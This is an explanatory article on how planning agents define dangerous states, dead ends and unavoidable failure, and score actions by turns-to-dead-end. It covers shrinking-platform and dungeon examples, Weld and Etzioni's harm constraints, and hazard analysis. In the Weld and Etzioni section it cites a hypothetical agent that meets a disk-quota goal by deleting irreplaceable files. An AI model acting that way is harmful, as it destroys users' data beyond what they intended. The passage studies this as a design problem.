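# How a Planning Agent Identifies Dangerous States and Scores Its Actions by Danger

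## How a planner represents states, actions and outside events

Automated planning is the branch of artificial intelligence that studies how a program can work out a course of action in advance. The program, called a planner, starts with a model of what is true now, what the agent can do, what each action changes, and what goal the agent should achieve. It then searches for actions that lead from the current situation to the goal. The agent may be a robot, an underwater vehicle or a character in a game.

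The world often changes while an agent works, though much of the theory assumes it doesn't. For example, ships cross the water where an underwater vehicle is taking samples, and a ship in the wrong place can spoil the vehicle's plan or sink the vehicle. A new plan will fix the first problem but not the second. In 2017, Lukáš Chrpa, Jakub Gemrot and Martin Pilát proposed in *Towards a Safer Planning and Execution Concept* that an agent should recognise certain states as dangerous and evaluate how its possible actions would change the danger. Making this precise requires a way to represent a world that changes on its own.

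### A crossing over shrinking platforms

The running example is one of the two test domains in *Planning and Acting with Non-Deterministic Events* (Chrpa, Gemrot and Pilát, 2020). It comes from the video game Perestroika, also known as Toppler. An agent moves between neighbouring platforms on a grid and collects resources. Solid platforms never change. The others are large, medium or small; they may shrink one size at a time, disappear after the small size, and later reappear as large. If a platform disappears with the agent on it, the agent dies.

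A simple example has four places in a row: a left bank, platform 1, platform 2 and a right bank. The banks are solid, but the platforms shrink. The agent starts on the left bank and has to reach the right one, with nothing to collect on the way.

### States, actions and plans

A *state* is the model's complete description of the world at one moment. Chrpa and colleagues write it as a set of atoms, which are elementary statements such as at(left), meaning "the agent is on the left bank", or small(p2), meaning "platform 2 is small". The set contains every atom that is true in that state, so any atom missing from it is false. The model must leave out nearly everything about the real situation. The standard textbook *Automated Planning and Acting* (Ghallab, Nau and Traverso, 2016) describes a planning model as an approximation that trades accuracy against computing time and ease of understanding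 for its users.

An *action* consists of three sets of atoms: its preconditions pre(a), the atoms it deletes, del(a), and the atoms it adds, add(a). The agent can apply action a in state s only if every precondition is true there, that is, if pre(a) ⊆ s. The result is a new state:

γ(s, a) = (s \ del(a)) ∪ add(a)

In words: take the old state, strike out what the action deletes, put in what it adds, and leave everything else alone.

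A *goal* is also a set of atoms, here just {at(right)}, and any state that contains all of them is a goal state. A *plan* is a sequence of actions in which each action is applicable in the state the previous one produces, and the last produces a goal state. With both platforms in place, the obvious plan is to move from the left bank to platform 1, then to platform 2, then to the right bank.

The model described so far is what the field calls classical planning. Ghallab and colleagues openly state its assumption that the state stays the same if the agent does nothing. They argue that a model that is wrong about the world may still be acceptable if the errors are rare and the consequences mild, since more faithful models can be much harder to build and reason with. That seems right when an error delays a delivery, but the argument is weak when a ship can run over the vehicle. In the lecture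 slides *Planning and Acting in Dynamic Environments*, Chrpa recounts a mine-hunting exercise with three underwater vehicles in the harbour of Leixões, near Porto. The vehicles carried out their plans successfully, but the slides list passing ships among the things the team did not consider.

### Events

An *event* is a change triggered by the environment rather than the agent. Chrpa and colleagues give events the same form as actions, with preconditions, deleted atoms and added atoms, and compute their results by the same rule. An event may or may not happen when its preconditions are true.

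The crossing needs one kind of action and five kinds of event. In the following encoding, x and y are neighbouring places and p is either of the two platforms.

| Action or event | Preconditions | Deletes | Adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent moves from x to y | at(x), present(y) | at(x), empty(y) | at(y), empty(x) |
| Large platform shrinks | large(p) | large(p) | medium(p) |
| Medium platform shrinks | medium(p) | medium(p) | small(p) |
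| Small platform vanishes, empty | small(p), empty(p) | small(p), present(p) | gone(p) |
| Small platform vanishes, agent on it | small(p), at(p) | small(p), present(p), at(p) | gone(p), empty(p) |
| Platform reappears | gone(p) | gone(p) | large(p), present(p) |

The fifth row represents the agent's death by deleting its location. Every move requires the agent to have a location, so it can never move again.

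The *noop* action, which is not listed in the table, has no preconditions and no effects. An agent that applies it does nothing for one turn.

### Taking turns

When the agent and the environment can both change the state, the model must specify the order in which they act. Chrpa and colleagues have them alternate, as in a two-player game. The agent applies one applicable action or a noop. The environment then applies any set of events, possibly empty, that are applicable in the resulting state and independent of one another. The agent observes the new state before its next turn.

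Two events are independent if neither deletes an atom that the other needs or adds. This keeps simultaneous events from contradicting each other. Changes to different platforms are independent because they involve different atoms. The two events that shrink a single platform are not independent, since one adds medium(p) and the other deletes it. The second is also not applicable while the platform is still large. A platform therefore shrinks by at most one size per turn.

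The alternation between the agent's actions and outside events is a simplification that affects how dangerous a state is. In their survey *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011) give the example of an office robot that reaches for the mail in the same unit of time in which new mail arrives. The robot gets the new mail if it arrives before the robot's grasp, and otherwise leaves it in the box. They also point out that some simultaneous changes can't be reproduced by any sequence of separate ones. For example, lifting one side of a table spills the glass of water on it, but lifting both sides together does not. Under strict turns, the agent always completes its action before the outside event happens. An agent stepping off a small platform therefore always gets off in time, which makes the step safer than it would be if the agent and the platform moved at once.

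Turn-taking is a common device. *LTLf Best-Effort Synthesis in Nondeterministic Planning Domains* (2023), which treats planning as a game between agent and environment, also uses it and has its own do-nothing action, "nop". The environment's response to a nop leaves the state unchanged, whereas in the model of Chrpa and colleagues the environment can change the state after a noop, so waiting on a shrinking platform is risky.

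To rule out a hostile environment, *On Eventual Applicability of Plans in Dynamic Environments with Cyclic Phenomena* (Chrpa, Pilát and Med, 2021) adds a fairness assumption that every applicable set of independent events has some chance of occurring. Events come from nature or from other agents pursuing their own goals, and no opponent deliberately withholds the helpful ones.

### One turn by hand

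Suppose platform 1 is medium and platform 2 is small. Leaving aside the permanent presence of the two banks, the state is

{at(left), empty(p1), empty(p2), empty(right), present(p1), present(p2), medium(p1), small(p2)}

The agent moves to platform 1. The preconditions at(left) and present(p1) are both in the set, so the move is applicable. It deletes at(left) and empty(p1) and adds at(p1) and empty(left). The intermediate state is

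{at(p1), empty(left), empty(p2), empty(right), present(p1), present(p2), medium(p1), small(p2)}

It is now the environment's turn, and two events are applicable. Platform 1 can shrink to small, and platform 2 can vanish because it is small and empty. These events are independent, so either, both or neither may happen.

| What the environment does | Platform 1 (agent here) | Platform 2 | Is the planned next move applicable? |
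|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | medium | small | yes |
| Platform 1 shrinks | small | small | yes |
| Platform 2 vanishes | medium | gone | no |
| Both | small | gone | no |

One action has four possible results, and the three-move plan covers only two of them.

### Policies and probabilities

A fixed sequence of actions cannot handle the cases in the last two rows. The agent needs a *policy*, a function that assigns an action to each state the agent may have to act in. Nau (2022), in *Deliberation with Nondeterministic Domain Models*, illustrates this with a harbour where the action "park" may leave a cargo item in either of two parking areas or, if both are full, in a transit area. The next action depends on where the item ended up. An agent with a policy observes the current state, looks up the action, performs it and observes again.

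One policy for the crossing is to apply noop on the left bank until both platforms are large, and then cross. The agent reaches the other side three turns later whatever happens, because in the worst case platform 2 has only just become small when the agent steps off it. This policy relies on the fairness assumption. Without it, the two platforms might never be large at the same time, and the agent would wait forever.

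The model so far lists what can happen but not how likely it is. A *Markov decision process* adds the probability of each possible next state for every state s and action a. It assumes (the Markov assumption) that the current state already contains everything about the past that matters for predicting the future. It also attaches rewards or costs, and a planner looks for a policy with high expected reward. Boutilier and colleagues show how to include events if the action always comes first and the order of the events makes no difference. One computes the effect of the action, applies each possible subset of events, weights each result by the subset's probability and combines the results into a single table of transition probabilities per action. If each platform in the crossing independently has a 30 per cent chance of changing in a turn, the four results above have probabilities of 0.49,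 0.21, 0.21 and 0.09. *Planning with External Events* (2013) takes a similar approach, representing events much like actions and giving each a fixed probability per unit of time. Somebody has to supply these probabilities, and for ships in a harbour they may be guesses.

### Why nobody plans for everything

Two events gave four results, and n independent events give 2ⁿ, since each may happen or not. Each result is the start of another turn. Nau similarly notes that if an action can cause any combination of k effects, a planner that lists outcomes one by one must list 2ᵏ of them.

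Even on a small grid, one step by the agent can have thousands of possible results. In one of the five-by-five grids that Chrpa and colleagues used, a platform is solid if its two coordinates are both odd or both even. The other 12 platforms shrink, and each always has exactly one applicable event, so a single step can lead to 4,096 different states. A nine-by-nine grid with the same pattern has 40 shrinking platforms and more than a trillion possible results per step.

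Planners exist for this kind of problem, which is called fully observable nondeterministic planning. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* (2026) defines it as planning in which the agent always sees the current state and an action leads to one of a set of possible next states. Chrpa and colleagues translated their twelve test problems, six with platforms and six with an underwater vehicle among ships, into this form and ran PRP, a well-known planner of this type. PRP solved the simplest ship problem in 987 seconds but did not solve any of the other eleven within half an hour, though all were solvable. In a later comparison, which Chrpa reports in the slides, PRP found policies for two ship problems on three-by-three grids and for none of the other fourteen tasks.

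PRP dates from 2012, and a newer planner might fail at a different point. Planners can also avoid some of the enumeration by exploiting structure in the problem, which is the main theme of the survey by Boutilier and colleagues. But the doubling with each additional event is inherent in the problem, so a faster planner only raises the number of events at which the doubling becomes unmanageable.

### Replanning, and where it goes wrong

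An alternative that takes less computation is to ignore outside events when planning. The agent makes a classical plan, starts to carry it out, and makes a new plan when the old one no longer fits the observed state. This is called *replanning*. *FF-Replan* (Yoon, Fern and Givan, 2007) describes a program that turns a probabilistic problem into a deterministic one, solves it with a classical planner, and replans whenever an action has an unexpected effect. The program won the 2004 international probabilistic planning competition and was the top performer on the 2006 problems, though it was not an official entry that year. Yoon, Fern and Givan found its success surprising.

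Nau calls a domain safely explorable if a goal state is reachable from every state. In such a domain, a replanning agent can always find another plan, and it eventually reaches the goal if the environment is fair. Replanning fails once the agent enters a *dead end*, a state from which no goal state is reachable whatever the agent does and whatever events occur. Nau's examples are a robot whose battery has run flat and a robot that has entered a set of rooms with no exit.

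Chrpa and colleagues measured how much this matters, with 100 runs per problem. An agent that replanned only when its next action was inapplicable succeeded in 49 to 98 runs on each ship problem and 1 to 24 runs on each platform problem. A second agent, which replanned after every event, did worse on all six platform problems. It succeeded in at most 15 runs on any of them, and in none on one.

The crossing shows why in the first row of the table of results, where the environment did nothing. The agent is on platform 1, platform 2 is small, and the next planned move is applicable. Nothing unexpected has happened, so the agent has no reason to replan. It steps onto platform 2 and the platform vanishes, so the first surprise kills the agent before it can replan. Replanning a turn earlier would not have helped, because a planner that ignores events would have produced the same step.

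The last row is worse in a way. Platform 2 is gone and the agent stands on platform 1, which is now small. Only an event can bring platform 2 back, so a planner without events finds no plan. If the agent waits for better conditions with a noop, the environment can remove platform 1 in that one turn. The left bank is a single step away, but going back brings the agent no closer to the goal, and nothing in the model marks staying put as worse.

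## What makes a state dangerous

A planner needs labels that mark some states as worse than others if it is to prefer stepping back to the bank over waiting on a shrinking platform. Researchers use several such labels, and papers can define the same one differently. Chrpa and colleagues call a state unsafe if outside events alone could turn it into a dead end. In *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems*, a state is unsafe if no policy can guarantee that the agent avoids failure. When an agent stands on a shrinking platform next to the bank, its state is unsafe by the first definition, because events alone could lead to a dead end, but safe by the second, because the agent can always step off. The definitions differ in whose moves count and in whether events are assumed to go well or badly for the agent.

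### Five definitions

A *failure state* is a state in which the harm the agent should avoid has already happened. Whoever builds the model lists these states, for example every state in which a self-driving car has hit a wall. Once a failure state is reached, nobody's further moves matter. In the crossing, the failure states are those in which the agent is dead.

A *dead end* is a state from which no goal state is reachable. Chrpa and colleagues write δ(s, π) for the set of all states that can result when the agent carries out the action sequence π from state s and the environment takes its turn after each action. A state s′ is reachable from s if s′ ∈ δ(s, π) for at least one π. From a dead end, the agent therefore cannot reach a goal state even if it chooses the best actions and events are as helpful as possible.

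An *unavoidable-failure state* is a state from which no policy is certain to keep the agent out of failure. However the agent acts, at least one possible course of events leads to a failure state. The agent again makes its best moves, but events are now hostile, as if an opponent picked the outcome of every action. One can compute the label with a value V(s) that starts at 1 for failure states and 0 for all others. For every state that is not a failure state, apply the rule

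V(s) ← min over actions a of ( max over possible next states s′ of V(s′) )

until no value changes. The minimum stands for the agent's best choice and the maximum for the worst result that events can give. The states that end with the value 1 are the unavoidable-failure states.

A *dangerous state* is a state that some sequence of events can turn into a dead end while the agent does nothing. The definition assumes the worst case about which events occur. A dead end is itself dangerous, because the sequence may be empty. Chrpa also assigns each dangerous state a number, the fewest turns in which events can produce a dead end.

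A *safe state* is one that no sequence of events alone can turn into a dead end. Every state is therefore either dangerous or safe.

The analysis treats the world as hostile, whether or not it is, because a guarantee must hold for every possible course of events, including the one an enemy would choose. This is compatible with the fairness assumption, under which both harmful and helpful events have a chance of occurring.

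### How the labels are related

If noop is always available and every failure state is a dead end, then every unavoidable-failure state is dangerous. An agent in an unavoidable-failure state s could apply noop forever, but no policy is certain to avoid failure from s, so some course of events still leads to a failure state. Noop changes nothing, so events alone caused the failure. Any events the environment applied in the same turn were independent, so applying them one at a time gives the same result. A sequence of events can therefore turn s into a dead end, which makes s dangerous by definition. It also follows that an agent in a safe state can always avoid failure by doing nothing.

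The argument holds only if noop is always available and the agent cannot reach its goal after a failure. Suppose a cart that cannot stop is rolling towards a drop, and the model represents the rolling as the cart's own action and offers no noop. The cart's state is safe by definition because no event threatens it, yet the cart will go over the edge. The second condition fails if, for example, an underwater vehicle can injure a swimmer and then finish its sampling. The model of Chrpa and colleagues always offers noop. A modeller can meet the second condition by removing every way out of the failure states, as *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* does when it translates the task of avoiding failure into the task of reaching a goal.

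However, not every dangerous state is an unavoidable-failure state. When platform 1 is small, an agent on it is in danger because the platform can vanish in one turn, but the agent can step back onto the left bank and stay there for good. In the four-place crossing, a living agent never faces unavoidable failure, because both platforms are next to a bank and the agent always moves before the platform does.

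This assumes that the agent and the environment strictly take turns, which Chrpa et al. (2024) call a strong assumption. If a small platform can vanish while the agent is still stepping off, an agent on it is already in an unavoidable-failure state. The danger label stays the same because it doesn't depend on the agent's moves.

A third platform makes failure unavoidable even with strict turns. Suppose the agent is on the small middle platform of three, and both neighbouring platforms are gone. The agent cannot move, and the environment may remove the platform under it. No policy can prevent this. But if each platform has a 30 per cent chance of changing in a turn, the agent has about a 54 per cent chance of still standing when a neighbouring platform reappears. The new platform is large, so the agent can then get to a bank. The state is therefore an unavoidable-failure state but not a dead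 end.

| State | Failure state | Dead end | Unavoidable failure | Dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent dead | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Agent on the small middle platform, both neighbours gone | no | no | yes | yes |
| Robot unharmed in rooms with no exit | no | yes | no | yes |
| Agent on small platform 1, left bank behind it | no | no | no | yes |
| Agent on the left bank | no | no | no | no |

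### Luck, confinement and a cliff edge

The middle platform shows how narrow the definition of a dead end is. If the agent's chance of survival were one in a million instead of 54 per cent, the state would still not be a dead end, because a goal state would still be reachable. A planner that avoided only dead ends could therefore still go there. The state is labelled dangerous, since a single event can kill the agent, but the danger label doesn't cover every state where the agent relies on luck. If a robot is in a room whose door opens on average once in a million turns, and nothing else threatens it, its state is safe. Under the fairness assumption the robot will eventually get out, though it may be too late to be useful.

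The robot in rooms with no exit is undamaged, and somebody could fetch it and use it again tomorrow. But it cannot reach its goal within the model, so it is in a dead end, just like a robot that has been through a crusher. Chrpa and colleagues mention damage and destruction as things that can happen to a robot in practice, but their definition refers only to the goal. Unavoidable failure is defined only by failure states, so it does not apply to an agent that goes round in circles forever without harm. Anyone who wants the robot to complete its mission and stay intact needs to specify a list of failure states as well as a goal.

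A robot at the edge of a cliff on a still day is in a safe state because no event can move it, even though one step forward would destroy it. Chrpa and colleagues accept that from a safe state, only the agent's own actions can lead to an unsafe state or a dead end. If events could lead to a dangerous state, further events could lead to a dead end, so the original state would not have been safe.

Calling the edge safe is reasonable as long as the robot's actions do what the model predicts, because the planner knows which step leads off the edge and won't choose it. But the wheels might slip. Actions in this model have deterministic effects, so the modeller has to represent slipping as an event. The edge counts as dangerous if the model includes an event in which a robot there slides off, and as safe if the modeller forgot that event. Whether a place counts as dangerous can therefore depend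 on whether the modeller assigned a source of harm to the agent or to its surroundings.

### Harm to others

Danger here means a threat to the agent's own goal. In the ship problems, the underwater vehicle's goal is to collect samples and return, and the model has no atom for damage to a ship or its crew, so no state's label would change if a small boat capsized while swerving to avoid the vehicle. To account for such an accident, the modeller would have to anticipate it and either add an atom such as afloat(boat) to the goal or include a capsized boat among the failure states. With the atom in the goal, capsizing would produce a dead end if nothing could right the boat again, and states in which events could capsize it would be dangerous.

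Weld and Etzioni (1994), in *The First Law of Robotics*, looked for a general way to handle such side effects. The title comes from Isaac Asimov's fictional law that a robot may not injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. In one of their examples, a user tells a software agent to bring disk use below 90 per cent, and the agent does so by deleting irreplaceable files that have no backup.

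Weld and Etzioni decided against explicitly modeling harm with a utility function, which ranks states of the world from better to worse, because of the computation it requires. A planner that needs the best plan may have to examine every plan instead of stopping at the first one that reaches the goal. They judged using a temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what is true at different times, to be intractable as well, because the agent would have to prove in this language that an action is harmless before executing it. They also decided against carefully engineering simple reactive agents to be safe, because an engineer would have to repeat the work for every new goal and for every user with a different idea of harm.

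They settled on constraints, which are less expressive than a utility function but easier to build into an ordinary planner. The constraint dont-disturb(C), where C is a logical sentence, forbids the agent to make C false. Let W₀ describe the initial state and Wⱼ the state after the j-th action of a plan. The plan satisfies the constraint if, for every j and every way θ of filling in the variables of C,

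if W₀ ⊨ Cθ, then Wⱼ ⊨ Cθ

The symbol ⊨ means that the description on the left implies the sentence on the right. The constraint requires every instance of C that was true at the start to be true after every action. The agent doesn't have to repair violations that existed at the start. Constraints of this kind cannot contradict one another, because an agent that does nothing satisfies them all.

A weaker constraint, restore(C), applies only at the end of the plan. For example, an agent may uncompress old mail files to search them if it compresses them again afterwards. Dont-disturb takes priority over direct orders, which take priority over restore.

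The planner checks the effects of each action against the constraints before it adds the action to a plan. Suppose the constraint is that every file must either have a copy on tape or still exist, and the agent is considering deleting paper.tex. Weld and Etzioni give the planner four possible responses:

- It can ignore the effect if it was already true at the start. Here it wasn't, because the file exists.
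- If the effect occurs only under some condition, the planner can make sure that the condition is false. Deletion has no such condition.
- It can make the effect harmless, in this case by copying the file to tape first.
- Otherwise it must drop the action and look for another way to reach the goal.

Each check is fast, because the time it takes grows only with the number of effects multiplied by the size of the constraint. But a constraint cannot express a trade-off, so the agent cannot accept a trivial disturbance in exchange for a large benefit. If every way of carrying out an order violates a dont-disturb constraint, the agent refuses the order. Ruling out actions can also force the planner to search much deeper for a plan, or to search without ever halting. Some harm is also a matter of quantity, such as how many eggs the agent breaks to make an omelette. Weld and Etzioni suggest telling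 the agent to use as little of a valuable resource as possible, but they concede that it may then have to compare every plan, which they wanted to avoid.

For an agent among ships and shrinking platforms, the most serious limitation is Weld and Etzioni's assumption, taken from classical planning, that only the agent causes change. Under this assumption only the agent can do harm, whereas the cliff-edge robot counted as safe because only events could create danger. If events do occur, the constraint gives wrong results. When another user deletes a file halfway through the plan, the agent counts as having violated dont-disturb although it never touched the file. Weld and Etzioni list this assumption among the open problems, along with harm through inaction. They feared that an agent with a duty to prevent harm might spend all its time looking for dangers instead of doing useful work, and they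 expected users to find it extremely annoying.

One way to separate the harm an agent causes from the harm others cause is to ask what would have happened if the agent had done less. Benninger (2018), in *Moral Planning*, a student project at the University of Freiburg, applies such a definition, by Lindner and colleagues. A plan is impermissible if it ends with a fact of negative value that leaving out some of the plan's actions would have prevented. Outside changes happen at fixed, known times, and the other user's deletion no longer counts against the agent if it happens whatever the agent leaves out. However, a plan with n actions has 2ⁿ − 1 shortened versions, and checking a plan is co-NP-complete, which means no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case. The definition also always permits doing nothing, even if a single action would save someone's life.

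### Danger and the intended action

The robot at the cliff edge is in no trouble until it intends to step forward. Sima, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Just-In-Time Memory for Proactive Embodied Safety*, make this intention part of the definition of danger. They study simulated household robots under the control of vision-language models, which are AI models that process images and text. A fragile item on a kitchen counter is safe until the agent plans to wipe the counter, and a dusty plate is harmless until the agent plans to put food on it. Sima and colleagues call these situational risks and define them by a function of two things, the state b that the agent believes it is in and the action ã that it is about to take:

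h(b, ã) = 1 if at least one safety rule matches b and ã together, and 0 otherwise

Some dangers, such as a running tap or a rag beside a heat source, depend on the state alone. These are called temporal risks, and the agent has to deal with them before it finishes the task.

A planner with an accurate model of the world doesn't need a separate kind of danger for intentions, because it can compute the state that an action would produce and label that state. *Algorithms for Deciding the Safety of States in Fully Observable Non-deterministic Problems* uses this approach to define a label for actions. A state and an action together are a *fault* if the agent could guarantee avoiding failure before the action but might reach a state where failure is unavoidable after it. Stepping off the cliff is a fault. Wiping the counter without moving the vase is also a fault if the modeller has listed a broken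 vase as a failure.

A vision-language model has no such table of states and consequences, so pairing the state with the intended action is useful in practice. In the system of Sima and colleagues, the model outputs its intended next action one step ahead. A second model keeps a graph of the objects in the house and their condition, including objects out of view. If a rule matches the graph and the intended action, the system updates the first model's instructions with advice on how to remove the risk and continue the task.

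They tested it on IS-Bench, a set of 161 simulated household tasks with 388 hidden risks. With it, the smallest model, Qwen3-VL-8B, completed 48.7 per cent of tasks with every risk dealt with, up from 18.4 per cent. Its overall completion rate, which includes unsafe completions, rose slightly, from 69.3 to 71.3 per cent. The main alternative in the study, prompting the same model to reason about safety at every step, raised safe completion to 30.2 per cent but reduced overall completion to 57.6 per cent.

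The results for risks that the agent has to remove before a particular action, roughly the situational ones, reveal more about the definition of danger. Alone, the small model dealt with 17.2 per cent of these risks. Giving it the graph, which described the state better, raised this only to 19.2 per cent, while the full system reached 46.8 per cent. The full system also supplied advice, so this isn't a clean test of pairing state with intention. A closer comparison is a variant in which Sima and colleagues replaced the exact match between state and intention with a search for rules that generally resembled the scene. It reached 26.8 per cent, so the exact match does seem to matter. But a hazard triggers nothing unless a rule for it already exists. Even with the full system, the small model failed to finish more than half of the tasks safely.

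### Hazards in safety engineering

Engineers usually describe danger in terms of hazards. The *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018), a guide to analysing hazards in complex systems, first defines a *loss* as anything a stakeholder finds unacceptable, such as an injury, pollution, a failed mission or a leak of sensitive information. A *hazard* is a system state or set of conditions that will lead to a loss under some set of worst-case conditions in the surroundings. A release of toxic material from a chemical plant is therefore a hazard even if the wind carries it away from the town and no one is hurt.

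The worst-case surroundings correspond to the hostile events in the definition of a dangerous state. In both definitions, rescue may still be possible. Two aircraft that come too close are in a hazardous state even if the pilots can avoid a collision, so the handbook calls for measures that prevent a loss once a hazard has occurred. But the two approaches treat bystanders differently. An engineer who follows the handbook begins by listing the people with a stake in the system and what each values, so the analysis has a fair chance of including the crew of the small boat. The planning definitions start from the agent's goal, which may not include anyone else.

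Leveson and Thomas also restrict hazards in two ways. First, a hazard must be a state of the system that its designers or operators can influence, so the direction of the wind cannot be one. A planner's state is not limited in this way and includes the positions of the ships along with everything else. Second, a hazard must be something to prevent. An aircraft in flight could suffer a loss in bad enough conditions, but aircraft are meant to fly, so "aircraft in flight" is not a hazard.

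Similarly, standing on a shrinking platform is dangerous by the planning definition, since events alone can kill the agent, but the agent cannot cross without doing it. A planner that avoided every dangerous state would keep the agent on the left bank forever. For the platform game, Chrpa and colleagues require only that the agent not move to or stay on a small platform and that it always have a way of escape to a solid one. An agent can follow both rules and still get across.

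## Counting the steps to a dead end

People who understood the platform game wrote its two rules, and a new domain would need new ones. *Towards a Safer Planning and Execution Concept* took a more general approach, in which the planner evaluates how each action affects the danger of the agent's situation. Its danger measure needs only a model with actions, events and a goal. It counts how many turns the environment would need to bring the agent to a dead end if the agent did nothing.

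### The danger count

Chrpa defines the count in his lecture slides. A dead end is 0-dangerous. A state is n-dangerous if events can turn it into a dead end in n turns while the agent only applies noop. If several values of n are possible, the smallest one counts. A safe state is ∞-dangerous. With D(s) for the count and noopᵏ for k noops in a row,

D(s) = min { k : δ(s, noopᵏ) contains a dead end }

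and D(s) = ∞ if there is no such k. For k = 0, the set contains only s itself. A low number means great danger. The count is in turns, so two platforms that shrink at the same time use up one turn between them.

An agent standing on a large platform is 3-dangerous, because the platform has to become medium, then small, and then vanish. To compare actions, however, a planner needs to know the danger of the states they lead to. The function dang gives the worst count the agent may face after an action sequence π:

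dang(s, π) = min { D(s′) : s′ ∈ δ(s, π) }

Standing on a large platform has a count of 3, but stepping onto one has a dang of 2. Chrpa and colleagues explain that the platform can shrink to medium right after the agent steps on it, and then needs only two more turns to disappear.

| Size of the platform | Count while standing on it | dang of stepping onto it |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 3 | 2 |
| Medium | 2 | 1 |
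| Small | 1 | 0 |

The same reasoning applies to waiting. If a state has a finite count of at least 1, applying noop gives a dang exactly one less than that count, because the environment may use the turn to take the first step on its shortest route to a dead end. Waiting in a safe state brings the agent no closer to a dead end.

The function gives the planner a reason to return to the left bank when the agent is on the small platform 1 and platform 2 has vanished, because waiting has a dang of 0 and stepping back to the bank has a dang of ∞. It also covers the robot at the edge of the cliff, where the state is safe but stepping forward has a dang of 0.

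Longer sequences are scored the same way. If both platforms are large and the agent sets off from the left bank, dang is 2 after the first move, 1 after the second and ∞ after the third, so the agent passes through danger but is certain to come out of it. If platform 1 is medium and platform 2 is small, dang is 1 after the first move and 0 after the second. The agent may then be dead before it can make the third move, so it is sensible to adopt the convention that dang stays at 0 for every longer plan that starts with these two moves.

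### The hero and the sword

Chrpa's example comes from Dark Dungeon, a simple role-playing game in which a hero has to get through a dungeon full of traps and monsters. Monsters move between rooms but cannot share a room with a trap or another monster. They can kill an empty-handed hero. A hero who has found the sword can kill monsters, but disarming a trap requires empty hands.

In the example, the initial state I is 4-dangerous, and Chrpa gives the following values:

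| Action sequence | dang |
|---|---|
| Right | 2 |
| Right, up | 0 |
| Right, right | 2 |
| Right, right, pick up the sword | ∞ |

One step to the right lowers the count by two, as would happen if the hero moved one room closer to a monster and the monster then moved one room closer to the hero. Going up next may get the hero killed at once. Going right again leaves the worst-case count at 2. Picking up the sword takes only one action, so the hero has a turn to spare, and no monster can kill the hero with the sword in hand.

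The example also shows why dang takes a whole sequence of actions as input. Waiting in the initial state has a dang of 3, since it uses one turn, while going right has a dang of 2. An agent that always took the single action with the highest dang would never go right here and would leave the sword where it is. A planner must look three actions ahead to find that the more dangerous first step leads to safety.

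The hero is safe only while holding the sword. To disarm a trap, the hero has to put the sword down, and the number of steps to a dead end may then become finite again.

### Why the exact value is expensive

To compute the count exactly, a program has to recognise dead ends, which is hard in itself. It must show that no sequence of the agent's actions and helpful events leads to the goal. Since the agent and the environment can each let a turn pass, the actions and events can come in any order, so finding a sequence that reaches the goal is a classical planning problem with the events as extra actions. Classical planning is PSPACE-complete, as Chrpa notes in his slides on FF-Replan, so every known method may need exponential time.

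The number of states is also a problem. Suppose all 12 shrinking platforms in the five-by-five grid are large and the agent waits on a solid platform. After one turn there are 4,096 possible states, as before. After two turns each shrinking platform may be large, medium or small, which makes 531,441 states. After three turns it may also be gone, which makes 16,777,216. To compute dang exactly, the planner has to take a minimum over all the states that a sequence can lead to, and it has to do this for every sequence it considers.

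### A cheaper value that is never too high

Chrpa, Pilát and Gemrot returned to the measure in a journal article, *Planning and Acting in Dynamic Environments: Identifying and Avoiding Dangerous Situations*, published online in June 2021. According to its abstract, the article presents a method for computing a lower bound on the danger count after a sequence of actions, a number that may be smaller than the true count but never larger. The procedure below is a reconstruction based on a technique that Chrpa and colleagues published in 2020 for another purpose, and the article's method may differ in its details. In the 2020 technique, the planner tracks every atom that events might have made true.

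The procedure starts with a list of *dead-end events*, which are events that can turn a state into a dead end when it wasn't one before. In the crossing, the only such event is a small platform vanishing with the agent on it. The procedure assumes that s is not a dead end and that the agent's own actions do not cause dead ends directly. It then works with a set M of atoms that may be true:

1. Start with M = s.
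2. For each action a in π, replace M with (M \ del(a)) ∪ add(a). If M now contains all the preconditions of a dead-end event, the bound is 0 and the procedure stops. Otherwise, find every event whose preconditions are all in M and put the atoms it adds into M. Ignore the atoms it deletes.
3. After the last action, continue to apply events in this way, one turn at a time. If a dead-end event first becomes applicable in turn k, the bound is k.
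4. If M stops growing and no dead-end event is applicable, the bound is ∞.

Suppose both platforms are large and the agent steps onto platform 1. After the action, M contains at(p1) and large(p1). The environment's turn adds medium(p1), but large(p1) stays in M because the procedure ignores deletions. In the first turn of waiting, M gains small(p1). In the second, M contains both small(p1) and at(p1), so the platform can vanish under the agent. The bound is 2, which is exact.

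The procedure is fast because it never enumerates the 16 million states. Once the agent has finished its actions, M never loses an atom, so it can grow at most as many times as there are atoms in the model. Each turn requires one pass through the list of events.

The result cannot be too high, because M always contains every atom that could really be true at that point. Any event that could really happen therefore has its preconditions in M, and the procedure allows it at least as early. The procedure may also allow events that are impossible in reality, which can make the result too low. For example, a robot is in an underwater station with an airlock. One event closes the inner door and opens the outer door, and another does the reverse. If both doors were open at once, the sea would flood in and destroy the robot. That can never happen, so if nothing else threatens the robot, its true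 count is ∞. But the procedure ignores the closing of a door. After one turn it treats both doors as possibly open, and the flood becomes possible in the second turn, so the bound is 2.

Chrpa and colleagues use another shortcut in a 2021 paper on ships and platforms to estimate the fewest turns in which events alone can bring about a given condition. For each variable in the condition, such as the position of a ship, they count the steps from its present value to the required one, then take the largest count. This also underestimates the true number, because it ignores that changes to different variables may interfere with each other.

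Underestimating the number of steps to a dead end makes the agent too cautious. The robot may waste time by leaving the airlock for no reason, and it may never reach the goal if every route appears too dangerous. An overestimate could lead the agent onto a platform that is about to vanish. Underestimating is usually better because the agent can recover from a wasted turn but not from a dead end.

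The bound is cautious only if the list of dead-end events is complete. If the modeller or the program misses one, the computed number can be higher than the true count. Chrpa and colleagues say that finding all dead-end events is generally intractable, and that polynomial-time tools identify only some of the dead ends. They suggest treating every event that no later events can undo as a potential dead-end event. For example, an empty platform's vanishing is harmless because the platform will reappear, but no later event can undo the agent's death. Some irreversible events do no damage, so this list may be too long, which again makes the agent more cautious.

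### What the agent does about danger

The agent compares the count with a threshold while it carries out its plan. Chrpa lists three possible responses when dang falls below the threshold:

- The agent escapes reactively, by choosing the actions with the highest dang.
- It makes a plan to reach a safe state.
- It makes a plan to remove the source of the danger, for example by fetching the sword and killing the monster.

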